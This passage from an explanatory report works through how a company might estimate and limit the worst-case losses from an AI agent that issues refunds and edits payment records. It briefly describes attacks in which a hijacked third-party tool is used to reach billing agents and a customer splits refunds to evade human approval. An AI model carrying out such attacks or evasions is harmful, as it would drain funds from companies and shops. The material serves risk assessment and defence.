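An insurer that excludes these harms has no reason to ask about them. The company then bears the whole loss, which should make it more interested in its own worst case, but only if someone there has noticed the exclusion.

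### A written worst case in court

Lawyers may advise a company not to write its worst case down. American judges sometimes assess negligence with a formula from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, that requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. Suppose the payroll company writes that it has a 0.5 percent chance each year of losing $40 million because its backups fail, which is an expected loss of $200,000 a year. A $10,000 annual test of the backups that prevented even a tenth of that loss would save $20,000, so a client's lawyer could use the company's own figures to argue that skipping the test was negligent.

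Companies have grounds for this fear. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ruled in 2020 that the bank had to give the people suing it a report by outside investigators. The bank's lawyers had helped commission the report, but the court concluded that the bank would have obtained a similar one anyway for business reasons. A worst-case estimate for a board or an insurer has an even more obvious business purpose.

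AI developers face similar pressure. In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents about the intrusion (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Earlier that year the Midas Project, a watchdog, used OpenAI's published safety framework to allege that the company had broken SB 53 by releasing a model without certain safeguards. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). A company that reads about such a dispute may promise less and write more vaguely.

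SB 53 does not resolve this problem. Its exemption from records requests keeps journalists and competitors from getting a summary from the state, but the law does not prevent a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy.

Refusing to write anything down is risky too. A court can find a company negligent for failing to discover an obvious danger, and an insurer in England can pay less on a claim if the company missed a fact it should have found. A written estimate can also help the company's defense if the company acted on it. A document is most likely to hurt the company if it identifies a serious danger and the company then does nothing for months.

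### Aviation's protected reports

Aviation has a system for collecting candid reports from people who fear punishment. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports.

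NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and files a report within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, if they meet conditions such as a clean recent record. Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than two million reports, which suggests that they trust the system, though the total does not show how many mistakes go unreported.

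California copied only the confidentiality. Developers send their summaries to a state office, get no reduction in penalties for candor, and receive no lessons drawn from one another's summaries. Anonymity would also be difficult because the law covers only large companies, and there are so few that an expert could often guess which one wrote a summary. The thousands of organizations that use agents would be easier to keep anonymous. For example, many of them could use what PocketOS learned about its token without knowing the company's name.

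Aviation's reporting system is a weaker model for worst-case estimates than for near misses, because it collects accounts of past events and a worst case may never happen. It also protects individual pilots from a regulator, but a company may be more afraid of client lawsuits, which a regulator can't waive.

Legislators could go further and bar clients from using a company's estimate as evidence against it, while still letting them obtain the underlying facts, such as what a credential allowed and when staff last tested the backups. This would make it safer for the company to write down a large estimate. But it could also hide the best proof that the company knew about a danger and ignored it, so the protection should probably end if the company does not act on the estimate within a set time.

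## A worked estimate for one AI agent

A company willing to write down its worst case still has to estimate it. The company, staff and sums in pounds in this example are all invented, but real incidents and studies help test its assumptions.

The company handles card payments for 20,000 small shops and sends each shop its takings at 6 a.m. every day. It is about to launch an agent that answers the shops' messages, refunds disputed charges and edits the shops' records. When the board asks how bad things could get, the managers say £50,000, because a billing fault two years ago cost about that much.

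### Step 1: List what the agent can reach

An engineer lists the agent's tools, then searches every file it can read for credentials and tests what each one allows.

| What the agent can do | Limit | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read shops' messages and records | None | It cannot recall a copy sent outside |
| Refund a charge | £500 per refund | Only if the recipient returns the money |
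| Edit a shop's record, including its bank account | None | Yes, until the 6 a.m. payout |
| Use a token from an old script, labelled "monthly reports" | None | It cannot recall a copied document |

The system accepts a total of 40 refunds or edits a minute. The token turns out to give access to the scanned passports of all 20,000 shop owners. If each stolen passport costs £300 in fraud and replacement, the total loss would be £6 million. The agent has no reason to use the token, but *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) counts dormant permissions as exposure because an attack can activate them. The engineer replaces the token with one that grants less access the same afternoon.

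Searching is safer than asking around because IT may not know about everything that teams have deployed. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, 70 percent said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track, according to The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act*.

The table's last column follows IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, whose framework for AI agents lists reversibility and the ability to write data among the factors that affect impact. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts actions more finely, into seven classes that include destructive changes, small payments, large payments and commitments to outsiders. Either scheme would help the engineer notice gaps, but both can make a dangerous permission look mild. In Chen's scheme, small payments go through without counting against the agent's risk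 budget, and a £500 refund could easily count as small. An edit to a bank account is reversible only until the money leaves.

### Step 2: Calculate a limit

The company next works out how much the agent could refund if it did nothing else, at full speed, until someone noticed. Staff check the refund totals at midnight and at 6 a.m., so a fault could run for six hours:

40 refunds a minute × 360 minutes = 14,400 refunds

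14,400 × £500 = £7.2 million

Nothing caps the total, and the refund account refills automatically from the company's main account. The managers' £50,000 would be gone in two and a half minutes.

This calculation uses prescribed assumptions, as EPA's rule for chemical plants does. It also shows that the £500 limit gives little protection, because a ceiling on each action does not limit the total. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) makes the same point about refund agents in general. Madhuri Chandoor, who founded a company that sells security for AI agents, gives The Next Web the example of a customer who asks for ten $50 refunds because a single $500 refund would need a human's approval.

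*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) similarly used permissions to work out the worst possible loss for 26 systems that trade or help to trade stock options. Thirteen could cause a loss with no upper bound. Of the 22 that could place orders, only four calculated and enforced a maximum loss beforehand. The paper relied mainly on documentation, which can be wrong. For example, one broker's two official descriptions of its agent were inconsistent about which orders it could place. The payments company should therefore test its agent's limits as well as check the documentation.

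A refund loss in the millions is plausible even without AI. In 2022 criminals exploited a flaw that made Revolut, a financial technology company, refund declined card payments with its own money. They took about $23 million, of which Revolut recovered about $3 million, according to Payments Dive. The Japan Times (2023) reports that the problem was discovered when a partner bank noticed that Revolut held less cash than expected. Both accounts rely on the Financial Times, which cited unnamed sources.

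The criminals began exploiting the flaw early in the year, but Revolut did not close it until that spring. The payments company's six hours may therefore be optimistic for a fault that does not stand out in the totals. One wrong £500 refund a minute for 30 days would cost £21.6 million, three times as much as the fast fault. The £7.2 million is an upper limit only for faults that staff would spot at their next check.

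### Step 3: Trace the harm through each system

The engineer and a colleague from customer service now divide "the agent goes wrong" into a separate harm pathway for each system. They assume an average shop takes £1,000 a day. If its takings go to the wrong account, the company replaces them after four days, and the shop loses £50 a day in late fees and missed sales.

| Harm pathway | Loss to the company | Loss to others |
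|---|---|---|
| The agent makes 14,400 wrong refunds | £7.2 million | None |
| It changes 14,400 shops' bank accounts just before the payout | £14.4 million | £2.9 million, borne by the shops |
| A faulty update from the agent's supplier causes the same wrong refunds at 50 payment companies | £7.2 million | £353 million, borne by the other 49 |

The worst case for the company and its shops is now £17.3 million, and it comes from the permission to edit records, which nobody had thought of as a way to move money. The company shouldn't add the refunds to the redirected payouts, because the two share the limit of 40 a minute.

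The supplier's fault does not raise the company's own loss, but it matters to an insurer that covers several of the 50 companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a workforce of independently minded employees has no equivalent shared flaw. An attack can also come through a smaller supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a customer support agent that uses a poorly vetted third-party scheduling tool. An attacker takes over the tool, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

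### Step 4: Collect private estimates

The limits show how much the agent could cost but not how likely any loss is. The company asks three people: the engineer, its fraud manager, and an outsider who investigates payment fraud at other companies. They see the permissions and pathways but not the managers' £50,000 or the calculated limits, since any of these could become an anchor. (The engineer could easily do the multiplication herself.)

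Each person answers alone. They first say how many of 100 similar companies would have to switch off such an agent in an emergency within a year. They then use the four-step question to estimate what one such emergency would cost everyone. The last column combines the two answers, assuming that costs follow a lognormal distribution.

| | Companies in 100 | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Confidence in the range | One-in-200-year loss |
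|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 8 | £30,000 | £150,000 | £750,000 | 60% | £2.8 million |
| Fraud manager | 4 | £10,000 | £50,000 | £250,000 | 90% | £150,000 |
| Outsider | 12 | £30,000 | £600,000 | £12 million | 90% | £14 million |

The engineer expects an emergency in 8 percent of years, so a loss with a 0.5 percent chance of being exceeded in a given year is one that about 6 percent of emergencies would exceed (0.5/8). Her highest estimate of the loss from an emergency is £750,000, but she is only 60 percent sure the loss would fall within her range, so her 95th percentile for a single emergency is about £3.5 million.

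The three answers differ by a factor of about 90, and testing the agent would not show which is right. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* gives the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance at each step. If the agent takes 300,000 actions a year, the engineer's 8 percent implies an h of about 1 in 3.6 million. A trial of 10,000 actions would almost certainly produce no harmful actions, whether she was right or ten times too optimistic.

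### Step 5: Score the estimates and pool them

The three also answer eight calibration questions, such as how long staff will take to notice a false refund that an auditor has planted. The true value exceeds the fraud manager's 95th percentile on three of the eight, which would happen 0.6 percent of the time if his upper limits were right. The engineer has one such miss and the outsider has none.

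Eight questions are too few to set performance weights, so the company uses the scores only to decide whom to ask again. After seeing his misses, the fraud manager changes his range to between £10,000 and £1 million, with a best guess of £100,000 and 80 percent confidence.

The company then pools the three distributions with equal weights. The engineer's distribution gives a 0.21 percent yearly chance of a loss above £6 million, the fraud manager's gives 0.05 percent and the outsider's gives 1.24 percent. The average is 0.5 percent, so £6 million is the pooled one-in-200-year loss.

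The fraud manager's new answer barely changed the pooled figure, which would have been £5.8 million with his old one. Without the outsider's answer, it would have been £1.8 million. Most of the pooled figure therefore depends on one person, and the calibration questions give little reason to trust her more than the others. They can reveal upper limits that are too low, but someone whose limits are far too high would also have no misses.

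### Step 6: Bring in a challenger

An auditor who gains nothing from the launch now examines the assumptions. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* similarly recommends that people outside the owning team set and review a refund agent's ceiling.

The auditor starts with a question from *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending limits for agents: "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" *Bounded Loops* reports that its own system had a limit that looked correct on inspection, although nothing enforced it. The auditor therefore attempts a £501 refund and sends a 41st request within a minute, and the system refuses both.

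She then asks to see the staff rota. On Saturdays the late shift ends at 9 p.m. instead of midnight, so nobody checks the totals for nine hours. In that time the agent could make 21,600 wrong refunds, worth £10.8 million. It could also change every shop's bank account in 8 hours and 20 minutes. The company would have to replace £20 million of takings and the shops would lose another £4 million, so the worst case rises from £17.3 million to £24 million. The three estimators see the new facts and keep their answers.

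The auditor also needs the power to delay the launch. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organization can't understand, monitor or contain its actions, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. By that standard, an agent that goes unmonitored for nine hours arguably isn't ready.

### Step 7: Write one page

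The board receives one page that starts with four scenarios. Each scenario's probability comes from the pooled estimates and covers any loss at least as large as the scenario's, whatever the cause.

| Scenario | Loss to everyone | Chance per year | Safeguards that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong refunds | £50,000 | 1 in 16 | None; staff stop the agent within minutes |
| Five hours of wrong refunds | £6 million | 1 in 200 | Staff do not notice until the next check |
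| Nine hours of wrong refunds | £10.8 million | 1 in 400 | The same, on a Saturday night |
| Every shop's payout goes to the wrong account | £24 million | 1 in 1,000 | The same, and nobody checks changes to bank accounts |

The rest of the page records what a reader needs in order to question these figures:

- The statement covers one copy of the agent for one year from launch.
- In the last scenario, the shops bear £4 million of the loss.
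- The chances rest on three people's judgment. Without the outsider, the 1-in-200 loss would be £1.8 million.
- The losses exclude fines, departing customers and harm at the supplier's other clients, which could reach £529 million in wrong refunds.
- Nobody knows whether a slow fault would show up in the refund totals.
- The company will review the statement on March 1, 2027, or sooner if it changes the model, the permissions, the number of copies or the staff rota.

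The estimate still includes the managers' £50,000, but as a loss to expect about once in 16 years. The two smallest probabilities are the least reliable because they depend heavily on the choice of a lognormal curve.

### Adding a cap and a faster stop

The company can now see what a safeguard would be worth. It considers stopping the agent within ten minutes, capping refunds at £100,000 in any 24 hours, and holding payouts for a day after any change to a shop's bank account.

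| Safeguards | Wrong refunds | Redirected or delayed payouts |
|---|---|---|
| None, with nine hours to detection | £10.8 million | £24 million |
| Staff stop the agent within ten minutes | £200,000 | £480,000 |
| Refund cap only | £100,000 | £24 million |
| Refund cap and one-day hold | £100,000 | £1 million |
| All three | £100,000 | £20,000 |

Under the original six-hour assumption, the cap would cut the refund loss from £7.2 million to £100,000, and a ten-minute stop would cut it to £200,000. The agent would reach the cap in five minutes, so with the cap in place, the faster stop would not reduce the refund loss any further. The cap would not reduce losses from payouts.

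A fast stop protects against every pathway, but only if someone or something notices the fault, decides to act and revokes the agent's access within ten minutes on a Saturday night, whereas the cap works without anyone responding. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) compared similar controls in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000. Their owner would tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. When a price alert prompted many agents to buy at once, limits on each order and each agent's rate let losses reach 2.4 times the tolerance on average. With a breaker that stopped all the agents once losses hit the tolerance, losses reached 1.03 times the tolerance if detection was instant and 2.2 times if it was delayed. A cumulative budget, charged before each purchase, kept losses within the tolerance in all 300 runs.

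The budget performed that well only because the simulation charged the right amount for each order. When it charged half that, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32 percent of runs. A refund is easy to price because it costs at most its face value, but an edit to a bank account has no obvious price, so the company holds the payout instead.

A refund cap would delay honest refunds on a day when many shops had a real complaint, just as the budget in Mohammadi's simulation let through only 14 percent of the sudden burst of purchases. A fault that stayed just under £100,000 a day could still cost £3 million in a month. All copies of the agent, and any helpers it starts, have to share one cap. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets out a formal version of this rule, in which a helper can never do more damage than the agent that started it.

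Once the safeguards are in place, the company should ask the three estimators for new estimates. It can recalculate the limits itself, but it can't assume that the 1-in-200 loss falls in the same proportion, because some of that loss may come from pathways that nobody listed.

### Which steps matter most

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Managers' first answer | £50,000 |
| 1. Permissions and credentials | £6 million from one forgotten token |
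| 2. Calculated limit on refunds | £7.2 million |
| 3. Harm pathways | Limit rises to £17.3 million |
| 4. Private estimates | One-in-200-year loss between £150,000 and £14 million |
| 5. Scoring and pooling | One-in-200-year loss of £6 million |
| 6. Challenge | Limit rises to £24 million |
| 7. Statement | Four losses from £50,000 to £24 million, each with a chance |

The first three steps raised the figure by a factor of nearly 350, using facts that the company could collect in a few days. Because the numbers are invented, they don't show that other companies would see the same pattern, but the arithmetic gives some reason to expect it. A calculated limit is a product, so an error in one factor changes the limit by the same proportion. If detection takes twice as long, the refund loss doubles. Detection time is also the factor a company is most likely to guess, so the rota and the planted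 refund are more useful than another round of estimates.

Steps 4 and 5 add the chance of each loss. An insurer needs those chances, but a board deciding whether to cap refunds may not, since a cap costs little and the limit alone is alarming enough to justify one.

### What nobody has tested

No study appears to have run these seven steps together and compared the result with what later happened. Evidence supports some parts, but it comes mostly from studies of other topics, such as students' answers to almanac questions. Wang and Saxena measured trading agents' potential rather than actual losses, and Mohammadi's agents existed only in a simulation.

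The order of the steps is also a guess. Listing the pathways first will probably raise the estimators' figures but may not make them more accurate. A large company could test this by running its agent on a copy of its systems with pretend money. It would plant faults, ask one panel to predict the losses with the list and another without it, and see which prediction was closer to the actual losses in the test.

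### What a small firm could drop

A firm with ten employees can skip the calibration questions and the pooling, and probably the private estimates too. It should keep the permissions list, the calculated limit and the harm pathways, and ask someone outside the firm to play the challenger for an afternoon. Its statement would then give limits but no probabilities, and should make that clear.

The organization could also sort the agent's permissions instead of estimating losses. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, scored each type of internal IT request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests alone and 30 percent with an engineer's approval, and does not handle the rest. This account comes from Dayos itself and gives no figures on mistakes,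 but the three questions take minutes to answer.

Starting with few permissions makes the estimate even easier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening an agent's access in phases, and a firm can repeat the multiplication at each phase. If an agent can refund at most £20, ten times an hour, and the firm searches for other credentials the agent could use and finds none, the agent can lose at most £4,800 a day in refunds. A firm that checks its refunds daily and can afford that loss could reasonably end its estimate there.
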